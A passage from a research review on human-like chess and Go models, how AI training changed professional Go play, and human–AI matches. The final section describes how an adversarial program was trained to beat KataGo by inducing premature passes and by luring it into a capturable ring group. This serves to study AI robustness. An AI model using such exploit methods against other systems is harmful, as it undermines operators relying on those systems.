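To test that, Dziwniel and Lu sampled moves from both models and scored them with Stockfish. In severe time trouble, the model without the clock lost about 15 centipawns less per move than people did, while the model with the clock was within 1.4 centipawns of them, a difference inside the margin of error. When players had plenty of time, the model without the clock played slightly weaker than they did, because it had learned an average of hurried and unhurried play.

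A model might detect time trouble from the board alone, since scrambles tend to produce certain kinds of position. Dziwniel and Lu therefore tested positions where the players had been in severe time trouble, keeping the boards fixed and changing only the time information.

| Who chose the moves | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| People | 11.6% |
| Model with the real clock | 11.4% |
| Model trained without the clock | 9.5% |
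| Model with the clock, told that the players had plenty of time | 9.0% |

Every row used the same boards, so the time information must have caused the fall from 11.4% to 9.0%. In a separate sample, the model's blunder rate rose steadily from 5.2% with a full clock to 8.8% with 2% of the starting time left.

Another test replaced each position's time information with that of a random position from a game with the same time limits. This kept the clock readings realistic overall but broke their connection with the board. The test used a larger model, with 79 million parameters, which had been 4.9 points more accurate than Maia-3 in severe time trouble. Shuffling the clocks removed 4.3 of those points.

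This probably overstates how much the clock adds, because a false reading misleads a model that has learned to rely on the clock, while a model trained without one learns to predict moves without it. The matched pair of smaller models, which differed by 2.45 points, is a better guide. Neither test shows directly how people would have played the same positions with more time, because the changed clocks affected only the model's predictions. But both show that the model uses the clock and doesn't merely recognise the type of position.

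The model with the clock also predicted thinking times more accurately. In severe time trouble, people took an average of 1.2 seconds per move. The model with the clock predicted 1.3 seconds and the one without it predicted 3.1, so a program using the timing of the model without the clock would look strange in a scramble even if its moves were perfectly human. Thinking time also depends on the move, since people recapture quickly but hesitate before a sacrifice. Taking the played move into account reduced the average error in predicted thinking time from 3.75 seconds to 2.33. Dziwniel and Lu have not tested whether opponents notice any of these improvements.

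Otter gained much more from time information, an average of 2.38 points across all ratings, although Kumar S used only rapid games, where severe time trouble should be less common. Adding the last 20 moves had already improved its accuracy by 5.24 points. These gains were probably so large because Otter's simplest version was weak, which left more room for new inputs to help. That version matched 47.6% of moves from the current board and ratings, while Maia-2 matched about 53% with the same kind of information, though on different games.

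Including details of the clock in the description raised UniMaia-Aux's accuracy by 0.7 points on Lichess games but lowered it by 2.1 points on games played over the board. The model was trained on online games, so details of slower tournament games may have made its predictions less accurate.

### Engine evidence and the strongest players

Maia-3 has a different weakness at the top of the rating scale. It learned little about how a player rated 3000 differs from one rated 2700, because its training gave all players above 2600 combined about as much weight as a single 100-point band lower down. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested whether engine evidence could help.

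Matilda starts with the 16 moves to which Maia-3 assigns the highest probability. The move played is among them more than 99% of the time. Stockfish scores these moves, and a small network learns how much to raise or lower Maia-3's probability for each one. Before training, the adjustments are all zero, so Matilda's predictions are identical to Maia-3's. Matilda can also use a style vector, a set of 32 numbers learned for each player.

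Carlson tested Matilda on later games by players in the training data and on games by some new players. He also trained two smaller models on the same data, one with Stockfish's scores and one without, to isolate the effect of the engine.

| Rating | Maia-3 accuracy | Accuracy of Matilda with style vector | Reduction in negative log-likelihood from engine scores, smaller pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 62.4% | 62.5% | not tested |
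| 2700–2800 | 62.9% | 63.1% | not tested |
| 2800–2900 | 60.8% | 62.3% | 2.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 59.8% | 64.1% | 5.1% |
| Above 3000 | 61.1% | 68.4% | 9.6% |

The jump at 2800 in Matilda's accuracy is partly artificial, because Carlson supplied no engine scores for blitz positions below that rating. He did supply them for rapid games from 2500 upwards, and at 2700–2800 Matilda reduced the negative log-likelihood by 6.8% in rapid games but only 0.4% in blitz. Some of that difference will be because Maia-3 learned only from blitz, but engine scores may well help below 2800 too. The smaller pair provides better evidence that engine scores help more as ratings rise, at least from 2800 upwards.

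Carlson interprets this as a sign of calculation. In his account, Maia-3 supplies the moves an expert would recognise as plausible, and the engine represents the expert's checking of a few of them. The engine scores improved the predictions most, by 41%, when Maia-3's top prediction was a tactical error and the player chose Stockfish's top move instead. When players chose a move other than Stockfish's top move, the scores worsened the predictions by about 4%.

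This split is weak evidence of how experts think, because any model that raises the probability of the engine's move will predict better when people play that move and worse when they don't. The overall gain shows that elite players find the engine's move more often than Maia-3 predicts. But as with Allie's search, the gain could come from patterns the network didn't learn rather than from players' calculation. Training on more high-level games without engine scores improved the predictions by only about 0.5%, so a shortage of examples doesn't fully explain the gain.

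Some of these players may have been using engines. Lichess has openly labelled bot accounts that play rated games, and it flags accounts that break its rules, for instance by cheating. Carlson checked the status of every account in his data and removed 2,892 of them. Depending on the sample, these accounts had supplied 12–42% of the unfiltered records at ratings of 2800–2900, 59–77% at 2900–3000, and 76–98% above 3000. He found essentially none among the club players he sampled, who were rated 1000 to 2500.

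With those accounts included, a "human" baseline for the highest ratings would have consisted mostly of engine play. In the filtered data used for the smaller pair, players rated above 2800 chose Stockfish's top move in about 49% of positions. Suppose that engine accounts choose it 90% of the time and supply 80% of the records. The combined rate would be (0.2 × 49) + (0.8 × 90) ≈ 82%. Top players would appear to agree with engines far more often, and make far fewer errors, than they do. An imitation model trained on the records would learn engine moves and score higher for playing them when tested on similar records.

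The Maia studies of club players are unlikely to have this problem, but any study of online players near the top of the scale needs such an audit. Removing known offenders still leaves in people who cheat without being caught, and their moves would make engine scores look more useful for predicting honest players than they are. After the audit, the test data above 3000 came from only 105 players, ten of whom supplied 39% of the decisions. But Matilda predicted better than Maia-3 for 91% of these players, so a handful of undetected cheats could not explain the whole result.

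A test in Go gives some further reassurance. Carlson used KataGo's human network in place of Maia-3 and a KataGo search in place of Stockfish. Search reduced the negative log-likelihood by 1.8% for professional games from 2014–15 and by 2.2% for those from 2025, a difference within the margin of error. Undetected engine use can't account for the 2014–15 result, because no program could yet beat the best professionals. Search made no measurable difference for strong amateurs, but Carlson searched their positions less thoroughly, so the contrast with professionals is less reliable.

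### Individual players

Players in the same rating band err in different ways. In this section's opening example, the same 20% of players might make the serious error every time. A model that knew who was playing could then exceed the 50% ceiling.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried this in 2022 by fine-tuning Maia, continuing its training on a single player's games. According to Carlson's summary, this raised accuracy by four to five percentage points but required at least 5,000 games per player. When a player had only about 1,000 games, the ordinary Maia was often better.

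Newer methods keep the network fixed and learn only a short list of numbers for each player, so they need much less data. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) describes one such method, Maia4All. It first learns from a set of prototype players with about 2,500 games each, then matches a new player to the prototypes and adjusts the result using as few as 20 games.

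Carlson measured how many moves his style vectors needed for players absent from Matilda's training data. Fitting a vector to only 10 moves made the predictions 0.8% worse, because the model overfitted to accidental choices. Fitting to about 60 moves, or roughly two games, neither helped nor hurt, and fitting to 500 improved the negative log-likelihood by 0.9%.

Starting from the average vector of players with similar ratings removed the early loss. The improvement was 0.81% before the model had seen any of the player's moves and 0.83% after 10, so almost all of this early gain must come from what players of that strength have in common. These vectors also contained much more information about rating than those that started from zero. When a method seems to personalise a model from very few games, researchers need to check that it has learned more than the player's strength.

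The gains from personal style were small even for players with long records. Among players rated above 2500, style vectors improved the negative log-likelihood by 0.4% and left move-matching accuracy at 62.8%. They changed how Matilda divided probability among reasonable moves but seldom changed which move it ranked first. The gain was larger for weaker players, reaching 1.4% at ratings of 1000–1250. It came mostly in the opening, where people have favourite lines, and disappeared when players had less than ten seconds left.

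Such small differences can still be enough to recognise someone. In 2021 McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a network that could identify players from their games with high accuracy, a task known as behavioural stylometry. Carlson's figures help explain how this is possible. For players above 2500, the style vector reduced the negative log-likelihood by about 0.004 per move. Over 100 games of 40 moves each, that adds up to 0.004 × 4,000 = 16. The personal model would then give the player's whole record a probability e¹⁶, or about nine million, times as high as the generic model would. The difference is almost invisible on one move but overwhelming over thousands. (Telling a player from the most similar other player would be harder than telling them from a generic one.)

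Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor measure of style. They gave Maia-2 a separate set of numbers for each of 16 leading players, including Capablanca, Fischer and Kasparov, and added a search of 100 steps per move. To measure style, they represented each move by the board before and after it, and placed it as a point on a map divided into 225 cells. They then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how often the player's moves and the model's moves fell into each cell. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

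| Model | Average move-matching accuracy | Average divergence from the player's games |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 fitted to each player | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Fitted model with search | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| The player's own other games | – | 0.046 |

Search made the model much worse at predicting moves but brought its overall distribution closer to the player's. The divergence between distributions captures something about individuals, since it never exceeded 0.069 for two sets of games by the same player, while the lowest value for two different players was 0.101. The model with search also averaged 0.101, so by this measure the best imitation was typically no closer to its target than the two most similar players were to each other.

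Search probably did not make the model play more like Fischer or Capablanca. The measure does not compare the model's move with the player's in the same position, and each cell covers many different moves. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that search may simply have smoothed the distribution. They also had the models without search play only their most likely move, which makes any model more uniform than the person it imitates. Sampling from the fitted model would have been a fairer comparison. Jacob and colleagues found that search with suitable settings slightly improves accuracy, so a 19-point fall in accuracy suggests that the search was overriding the human predictions.

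The general point about accuracy still holds, and Carlson's result supports it more directly. His style vectors improved the predicted probabilities for thousands of players without changing the accuracy figure. A good test of style should give a higher score for those improvements and also check whether the model plays like the right person in the same positions.

### What data filters remove

Many of the figures in these studies depend on which moves the researchers left out. They usually have good reasons to exclude moves, but each exclusion narrows the range of play that the result covers.

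| Moves left out | Example | What the result then describes |
|---|---|---|
| Openings | Maia-3's test omits the first ten half-moves of each game | Choices after the most heavily memorised moves, without much of each player's repertoire |
| Games at other speeds | Maia-3 uses only blitz games and Otter only rapid | Play at that speed |
| Time scrambles | Maia-3's test omits everything after either player first has less than 30 seconds | Players who still have some time to think |
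| Bots and flagged accounts | Matilda omits both | People, plus any undetected cheats |
| Players with few recorded moves | Matilda's main group of players above 2500 had at least 600 each | Regular players |

Dziwniel and Lu measured the effect of Maia-3's filters by removing them in stages. Only 35% of their test positions passed every filter. On those positions, Maia-3 matched 57.5% of human moves, and their larger model that uses the clock did 0.4 points better. Adding back openings and time scrambles lowered Maia-3's accuracy to 57.0% and widened the gap to 0.6 points. When games of all speeds were included, Maia-3 matched 55.5% and the gap was 1.3 points. This last comparison puts Maia-3 at a disadvantage because its training data contained no bullet games (the fastest common type), but it is the relevant comparison for a program that has to play bullet.

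Filters don't always make a new method look less useful. A similar but weaker filter on openings and scrambles raised Matilda's improvement in negative log-likelihood at ratings above 3000 from 21.9% to 24.2%, although the margins of error overlap. For Otter, however, move history and time information together added 12.6 points during each player's first five moves, compared with 7.6 overall, so a test without openings would have missed the part of the game where they helped most.

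Which positions to filter out depends on what the model is for. A coach who wants to know which mistakes a student makes with time to think can reasonably ignore time scrambles and memorised openings. A test of a blitz sparring partner needs the scrambles, because people blunder most in them and a program that plays them too well could otherwise pass. A study of personal style needs the openings, because much of the evidence about individual players comes from them.

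## Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, by four games to one. DeepMind described how the program worked but did not release it, so professionals could not yet train with a program of that strength. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) dates the change in training to February 2017, when a public program called Leela began using similar methods and became stronger than any person. A successor, Leela Zero, appeared a few months later, and South Korea's national team trained with it. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in 2020, said he used such programs to study their suggested moves and to predict his opponents' openings. Professionals may not consult a program during a game, so programs can affect their moves only through what the players learned beforehand.

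Results of games between professionals cannot show whether this training made them better as a group, because each game has one winner and one loser, so the average score is 50% every year. Ratings have the same limit because they depend only on the gaps between players. If every professional became good enough to beat their former self 60% of the time, win rates and rankings would stay the same. Using a fixed program to measure loss per move avoids this problem, since it applies the same standard to moves from 1950 and 2021.

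### Seventy years of moves on one scale

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) scored more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. It covered only the first 60 moves of each game, because *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) suggested that players had learned mostly about that stage. For each move, KataGo simulated 10,000 game patterns, or about 58 billion in all, to choose its own move and estimate the win probability after that move and after the player's. The quality score is 100 minus the number of percentage points by which the player's win probability falls below that of KataGo's choice, so a move that is 2.5 points worse scores 97.5.

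Shin and colleagues calculated each player's median decision quality for each year, then estimated how the years differed after adjusting for each player's usual level. This adjustment means that the arrival of stronger new players would not by itself produce a rise. Decision quality changed little between 1950 and 2016, then increased sharply.

They also measured how early each game departed from all earlier recorded games. If a game's first nine moves appear in the same order in an earlier game, but its first ten do not, move 10 is the novel move. The novelty score is 60 minus the number of that move, so here it is 50. The score fell for decades, as expected, because every new game adds to the record and makes it harder to be original. After 2016, it rose sharply.

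To connect the two findings, Shin and colleagues compared the quality of novel moves and all other moves, controlling for the player and the move number. The table gives move quality in percentage points, relative to non-novel moves played before superhuman programs appeared.

| Type of move | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel move | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |
| Any other move | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |

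Novel moves were clearly worse than other moves before AlphaGo, but almost as good afterwards. Shin and colleagues suggest that Go programs encouraged players to try new moves, which may have improved their decisions.

The novel moves themselves cannot have contributed much to the improvement. Each game has only one by this definition, so they make up roughly one in 60 of the moves scored and account for about 3% of the average gain. A novel move could lead to positions in which players make better moves, but this comparison doesn't test that. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

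### Did players just memorise the programs' moves?

Professionals might have improved simply by learning the programs' openings by heart. Shin and colleagues ran several tests of this explanation.

About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice. When Shin and colleagues removed these, the remaining moves showed a similar improvement after 2016, so players were not just reproducing KataGo's first choices. But many players had trained with other programs, such as Leela Zero. If a player memorised Leela Zero's top move and KataGo rates that move almost as highly as its own, the move would still be in the sample, with a very small loss.

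Shin and colleagues then looked at moves 21 to 50 and found that quality still improved. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so players could hardly have memorised the best reply to the exact position. This is better evidence, but players may still have used memorised corner sequences. Go players often settle the corners one at a time, so a position at move 25 can be new as a whole but familiar in one corner.

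The next test examined how players replied when an opponent first departed from KataGo's recommendations. A player who had memorised only the recommended sequence would have to think for themselves. These replies had improved too, although professionals can also study the most common departures in advance.

In the last two tests, Shin and colleagues checked whether players were copying their novel moves from programs. They first counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and these still came earlier in the game after 2016. They then added 600,000 moves from games that a program played against itself, dated to just before superhuman programs appeared. If players had been copying new ideas from these programs, many of their novel moves should no longer have counted as novel, but the trend hardly changed. However, 600,000 moves is only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, and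 professionals may have seen many others in their own study.

These tests show that memorising whole openings is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, as Shin and colleagues also conclude. They do much less to rule out the possibility that players memorised corner sequences and common replies.

### Separating the programs from a general trend

A jump after 2016 does not prove that the programs caused it, since other things may have changed at the same time. To investigate, Choi and colleagues compared players who were more and less likely to have used the programs.

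Researchers used Leela Zero as a benchmark to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 players. Before February 2017, players lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of win probability per move compared with Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards the loss was about 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of 30.5%.

That is a large change because it adds up over the 15 moves each player makes in the first 30. If a typical player from after the release met one from before it, the later player would gain about 15 × 0.76 ≈ 11 percentage points by move 30. By Leela Zero's estimate, this would raise the later player's chance of winning from 50% to roughly 61%.

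The improvement was also gradual. Before the release, quality had been rising by 0.007 points per quarter. In the first quarter after it, quality was about 0.2 points higher than the model's starting level, and it then rose by about 0.12 points per quarter. We would expect this pattern if players were learning from the programs over time.

Choi and colleagues had no records of who trained with a program, so they used age as a substitute. They expected players under 27, the median age, to have taken up the programs more readily than older players. Their estimate of the extra effect on younger players is

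(young after − young before) − (older after − older before)

For instance, if younger players improved by 0.90 points and older players by 0.63, the estimate would be 0.27. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that helped both groups equally, such as a general rise in standards.

Younger players improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones, depending on how Choi and colleagues allowed for differences between individuals. Younger players' rate of playing Leela Zero's first choice also rose by 3.1 percentage points more than older players' did, while their rate of playing one of its top five choices rose by only 1.8 points more. Choi and colleagues argue that learning from a program should produce this larger difference for first choices, because players study the program's best move more than the alternatives.

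The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Young players are still developing, so they might have improved faster even without the programs. This is less likely because the two groups played at a similar and fairly stable level in the two years before the release, but two years is a short time. Younger players might also have been quicker to learn from AlphaGo's published games, or from each other. They would then still have learned from AI, but not by training with a program.

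The method also probably underestimates the total effect, because many older players used the programs too. The difference of 0.20 to 0.27 points is at most about a third of the overall improvement. The programs probably caused some of the rest, but the age comparison cannot show how much.

Chess offers a cleaner comparison because chess computers became available to players in Western Europe from 1977 but to Soviet players only from 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this gap in *Training with AI*. According to Choi and colleagues, the study found that the computers helped players who had started out weaker and had few chances to practise against people.

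Those computers were still weaker than the best players, so they were useful mainly as practice partners. In Go, the programs could also show professionals better moves than any person knew. Choi and colleagues found that professionals at all skill levels improved, although the weaker ones gained more. A program can therefore help people improve without being superhuman, but the best players may need a superhuman one.

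### New openings, but fewer of them

Shin and colleagues found more novelty after 2016, but Choi, Kang and colleagues, who made the age comparison, found less variety. Their paper *The dual edges of AI* (2025) studied corner sequences in professional games from 2003 to 2021. Go players call established corner sequences joseki and have traditionally valued them for giving both sides a fair result. Choi and colleagues defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner, and used the first corner in which the players fought.

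Before 2017, the four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of the total each year. The top four's share then rose to as much as 37%. The most common pattern of the later period had almost never occurred before, but soon made up 18.7% of the total. The new patterns were also better balanced between the two players than the old ones, according to the programs' evaluations.

Choi and colleagues also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is. If pattern i has a share sᵢ of the total, the index is

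H = Σ sᵢ²

H, which measures how concentrated play is on a few patterns, rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05. Its inverse, 1/H, is the number of equally common patterns that would give the same value, so professionals went from using the equivalent of about 200 patterns to about 20.

The strongest players converged most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those begun by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those begun by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because the programs don't explain their moves, so it takes a very strong player to understand a new pattern and know how to continue. Top players may also spend more time studying with programs. This is consistent with the finding that weaker professionals improved more, since they were losing more per move to begin with and could gain a lot from a smaller change in their openings.

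The findings on novelty and variety are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Shin and colleagues compared the whole-board sequence in each game with those in all earlier games, while Choi and colleagues compared patterns in a single corner among games from the same year.

Suppose 5,000 earlier games contain an old corner pattern and only 50 contain a new one. A game that starts with the old pattern may match one of those 5,000 games for many moves, but a game that starts with the new pattern will probably differ from every earlier game much sooner. If every professional switched to the new pattern, novelty would rise while variety fell. Novelty would then decline as games with the new pattern accumulated, unless players kept finding new ideas.

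This account fits Beheim's (2025) finding that professional openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilised, as reported in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026). Rapid change would produce many novel games, even if most players ended up with the same few openings.

Researchers still disagree about what the changes mean. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged people to explore, while Choi and colleagues emphasise that players put the programs' recommendations ahead of their own preferences. A rise in novelty cannot settle this, because a player who invents a new move gets the same novelty score as a player who is the first to copy one from a program.

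### Tension on the board

In a preprint from October 2026, Cerioli and colleagues studied how far the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another. In some positions, players can treat each area as a separate problem, while in others a move in one corner affects whether stones on the far side survive.

They represent each position as a network. Its nodes are groups of connected stones and contested zones, which are empty areas that neither player clearly controls. To find the zones, they use KataGo's estimate of who will own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. They then place an extra stone at random and see how these estimates change, repeating this with several different stones. The link between nodes i and j has the weight

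w = e^(−d/L) × |average of ΔᵢΔⱼ| × √(EᵢEⱼ) / 19

Here d is the distance between the two nodes, L is a distance scale that shrinks as the board fills up, and Δ is the change in a node's estimated ownership. E strengthens the link between two groups when they are close to being captured, and between a group and a zone when the zone is large. The 19 is the width of the board.

Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of all these weights. If six groups form three separate pairs, each with a link of 0.5, the tension is 0.5. If every group has a link of 0.5 to each of the other five, the tension is 2.5. Tension therefore increases when many parts of the board depend on each other at once. For each set of games, Cerioli and colleagues add up the average tension over the first 200 moves.

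The study measured tension in games from major professional tournaments between 1980 and 2026, with about 150 games for each four-year period. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Leela Zero's games had slightly higher tension than those of recent professionals.

The rise began before any Go program was superhuman. Cerioli and colleagues note that it coincided with the first programs to use a more effective kind of search, such as Crazy Stone. But Go programs of that period only played at amateur level, so professionals had little reason to imitate them. Something other than Go programs probably started the rise, although AlphaGo and its successors may have accelerated it. Cerioli and colleagues also didn't follow the same players over time, so part of the trend may reflect a change in who was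 playing.

The evidence that professionals became more like programs is also not entirely consistent. Their games moved closer to those of strong programs in the number of stones captured. But they played slightly closer to the previous move, and more often next to enemy stones, than professionals did before 2016. Programs in computer tournaments did the opposite, though these programs ranged from amateur to superhuman strength and were often badly mismatched. Leela Zero's habits were already close to those of people.

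### Why tension rises with skill in chess and falls in Go

Cerioli and colleagues also measured tension in online Go games by players from 18 kyu, a beginner's rank, to 9 dan, the highest. Tension fell steadily as rank rose, so higher tension does not mean better play. The weakest players' games had even higher tension than those of a program that chose legal moves at random.

In chess the relation is reversed. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (Cerioli, Lee and Servedio, 2025) found that tension increased almost linearly with rating, from 1000 to 2700. It also increased with Stockfish's search depth, though less regularly. Tension peaked higher in grandmasters' games than in games between top engines, but the engines kept it high for longer. Cerioli, Lee and Servedio think that people can handle very complicated positions in openings they have studied, and simplify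 once they have to calculate for themselves.

Part of the contrast comes from the rules. Chess players can reduce tension by exchanging pieces, and weaker players may do this because they find complicated positions hard to manage. In Go, stones stay where they are unless the opponent captures them. Beginners tend to fight at close quarters and leave many weak groups, so when they try to settle a position by capturing stones, they may complicate it further.

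The two measures also differ. In chess, a link exists when a piece attacks or defends another piece or controls an empty square, so the rules determine the network. In Go, the strength of each link depends on KataGo's estimates and on several choices about distance and vulnerability. Some of the contrast between the games could therefore come from how the researchers defined tension.

Cerioli and colleagues argue that general improvement can't explain professionals' rising tension, because among online Go players, better ones have lower tension. This is reasonable if the same pattern holds among professionals, who are much stronger than most online players. Tension started rising around 2008, while Shin and colleagues found little improvement in quality until after 2016, which gives some support to the view that tension and quality are separate.

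### Players who train with the judge

All the Go studies that score moves share a weakness. Professionals train with programs similar to those that later score their moves, so a player who copies a program's choices will score better whether or not those choices are right.

Suppose two opening moves are equally good, but a program wrongly rates the first one percentage point higher than the second. If half of all professionals choose each move, their average loss is 0.5 points by the program's estimate. If they all train with the program and switch to the first move, their estimated loss falls to zero. This would appear as an improvement of 0.5 points, two-thirds as large as the one Choi and colleagues found, although nobody had become better at Go.

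Guid and Bratko's defence of their ranking of chess champions depended on the engine's errors being independent of the players'. Those champions had at least not trained with the engine used to score them. Today's Go professionals have trained with programs closely related to KataGo and Leela Zero, so we should expect them to share some of these programs' errors.

This kind of illusion probably does not explain the whole improvement. The programs are far stronger than any professional, so most of their large disagreements with human players should be the players' mistakes. Choi and colleagues found that the improvement came mainly from fewer moves that lost at least 10 percentage points and from smaller worst mistakes. A program might easily misjudge the difference between two good opening moves by one point, but errors of ten points should be much less common. However, Cerioli and colleagues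 point out that programs of this type can badly misjudge certain arrangements of stones.

Even if the improvement is mostly real, it could come from imitation, understanding or both. The difference doesn't matter for measuring the quality of play, because a player who copies a good move without knowing why it works has still made a better move. But we need to know how professionals play when they have nothing to copy to decide whether they have learned something general about Go.

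| Check | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring with a second program | Errors peculiar to one program | Errors shared by programs with similar training |
| Scoring later moves | Memorised whole-board openings | Memorised corner patterns, and extra time for later moves |
| Scoring replies to an opponent's departure | Memorising a single recommended sequence | Prepared answers to common departures |
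| Scoring unfamiliar positions | Most kinds of memorisation | Errors shared with the scoring program |

Two studies have already partly done the first check. Shin and colleagues used KataGo, Choi and colleagues used Leela Zero, and both found a clear improvement of roughly similar size. But both programs learned mainly by playing themselves, with similar networks and search, so they may well favour the same moves. A program built on different principles would provide a better check, provided it was also strong enough to identify the professionals' mistakes.

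Cerioli and colleagues compared KataGo's estimates of who would own each point with Leela Zero's in 50 positions. The estimates mostly agreed well, with correlations of about 0.70 to 0.98. This makes it less likely that their network depends on a quirk of KataGo, but they did not use Leela Zero to recalculate the historical rise in tension. Their chess measure avoids the circularity because it doesn't depend on an engine's judgement, but for the same reason it cannot show whether a complicated position was a good one to enter.

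Later moves are useful evidence because players have less chance to prepare them. But Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on corner patterns and more on the later stages of the game. Players who save time by memorising the opening could make better moves later because they can think for longer, even if they don't understand the game any better. To separate the effect of better understanding from that of extra thinking time, researchers would need to compare later moves on which players had spent similar amounts of time.

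Unfamiliar positions would provide the best evidence, but they are hard to find in tournament records because professionals choose their openings and steer towards positions they have studied. Researchers could give players positions they are unlikely to have prepared, and test the same players before and after they study with a program. The teaching experiments with chess grandmasters use a similar design. For Go, the moves should also be scored by a program the players have not trained with. If the players improved on those positions, they would have learned more than a set of moves to repeat.

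## Matches and experiments with superhuman players

Most of the evidence so far comes from games that people would have played anyway. In a match or an experiment, researchers choose the opponents, the conditions and sometimes the positions, so they can test situations that rarely arise in ordinary games. The results may not hold for other opponents or conditions.

### Twenty games of chess with hidden pieces

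In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. There is no check or checkmate, and a player wins by capturing the enemy king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro as the first superhuman program for this game.

Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has observed. The list can contain about a million positions, too many to analyse, so on each move Obscuro samples a few hundred at most. It then approximates an equilibrium strategy for play from those positions, with a method related to the one in the poker program Cepheus. Stockfish estimates who is winning in positions further ahead.

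The main test of Obscuro was a 20-game match against the person ranked first on Chess.com's list for the game in August 2024. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds per move. They played ten games a day for two days, so the person could study the first ten overnight. Obscuro won 16 games and lost 4.

Two equal players would produce a score this lopsided, in one direction or the other, only about 1.2% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of Obscuro's advantage is much less certain. A score of 80% corresponds to a rating gap of

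400 × log₁₀(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 241 points

With only 20 games, a 95% confidence interval for the expected score runs from about 56% to 94%, equivalent to a rating difference of roughly 45 to 490 points. Even this range assumes the games were independent, which they would not be if the player was learning or getting tired.

Obscuro also played 117 games against people rated between 1450 and 2006. Zhang and Sandholm left out 17 of these for reasons such as disconnections and opponents who lost on purpose, and Obscuro won 97 of the other 100. Even if it had lost all 17, it would have won 83% of all 117 games.

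The match does not show how the two players would compare in slower games. In a 40-move game, the time limit allows an average of 6.5 seconds per move. Zhang and Sandholm chose this limit because it was the most popular on Chess.com, and people rarely play Fog of War chess slowly. When Zhang and Sandholm tested Obscuro against itself, the version with 16 seconds per move scored 52.3% against the version with 8 seconds, a gain of about 16 rating points. If people gain more than that from extra time, Obscuro's advantage would be smaller in slower games.

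The human standard is also lower than in ordinary chess. Chess.com listed 19,150 active Fog of War players in April 2025, far fewer than play chess, and they have had less time to work out good strategies. The best current player may be some way below the level people could reach.

The score also doesn't show where Obscuro's advantage came from, because the game requires both chess calculation and reasoning about what the opponent knows. Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish's evaluation with a simple one based on the pieces and the number of visible squares, and the original program scored 81.9% against this version. Ordinary chess knowledge is therefore a large part of Obscuro's strength. But the simple version still scored 55.0% against the previous best program, so the search method helps too. Neither result shows whether Obscuro reasons about hidden pieces better than the top human player.

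It is unclear whether someone could learn to beat Obscuro. To save time, it ignores some positions that could in theory affect the right decision, so its strategy is not guaranteed to be close to equilibrium. It also never randomises among more than three moves. This limit made Obscuro much stronger, with a score of 70.2% against a version without the limit, but might also make it easier to predict. The top player had one night to look for weaknesses, whereas the professionals who faced Libratus had 20 days.

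### Equal speed on average

Comparing people and programs fairly is harder in a game without turns. In StarCraft II, both players build armies and fight at the same time, so the speed of their commands matters as well as the quality. Dharna and colleagues mention DeepMind's AlphaStar among the programs that challenged top players in such games. In the victories over two professionals that DeepMind presented in January 2019, AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute than its opponents. Critics replied that it had acted faster in short bursts than any person could.

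Both claims can be true. Suppose a person averages 300 actions per minute over a ten-minute game and reaches 500 during battles. A program makes 200 per minute for nine and a half minutes and 1,500 per minute for the remaining half-minute. Its average is

(9.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 1,500) / 10 = 265

The program is slower overall but three times as fast in the battles, which may decide the game. People also tend to click repeatedly when one click would do, which raises their average speed without helping them.

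DeepMind later put a tighter cap on the number of actions AlphaStar could take within a few seconds. This directly limits bursts of fast actions, so a win under the cap is better evidence of good strategy. The conditions still aren't equal, because a person has to move a mouse accurately and sometimes misses. A fair comparison would measure both players' speed and precision in the same kind of moment, such as the first seconds of a battle.

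### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

KataGo is far stronger than any professional in ordinary games of Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

The attacker learned by playing fixed copies of KataGo instead of playing itself. It looked ahead by using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random moves against an early, weak version of KataGo, and Wang and colleagues gave it stronger versions to play as it improved.

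A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was still behind under the scoring rules for computer play. The attacker won 99.9% of games, though only against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

A second attacker, trained against the patched version of KataGo, exposed a more serious flaw. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often this estimate falls only one move before the capture.

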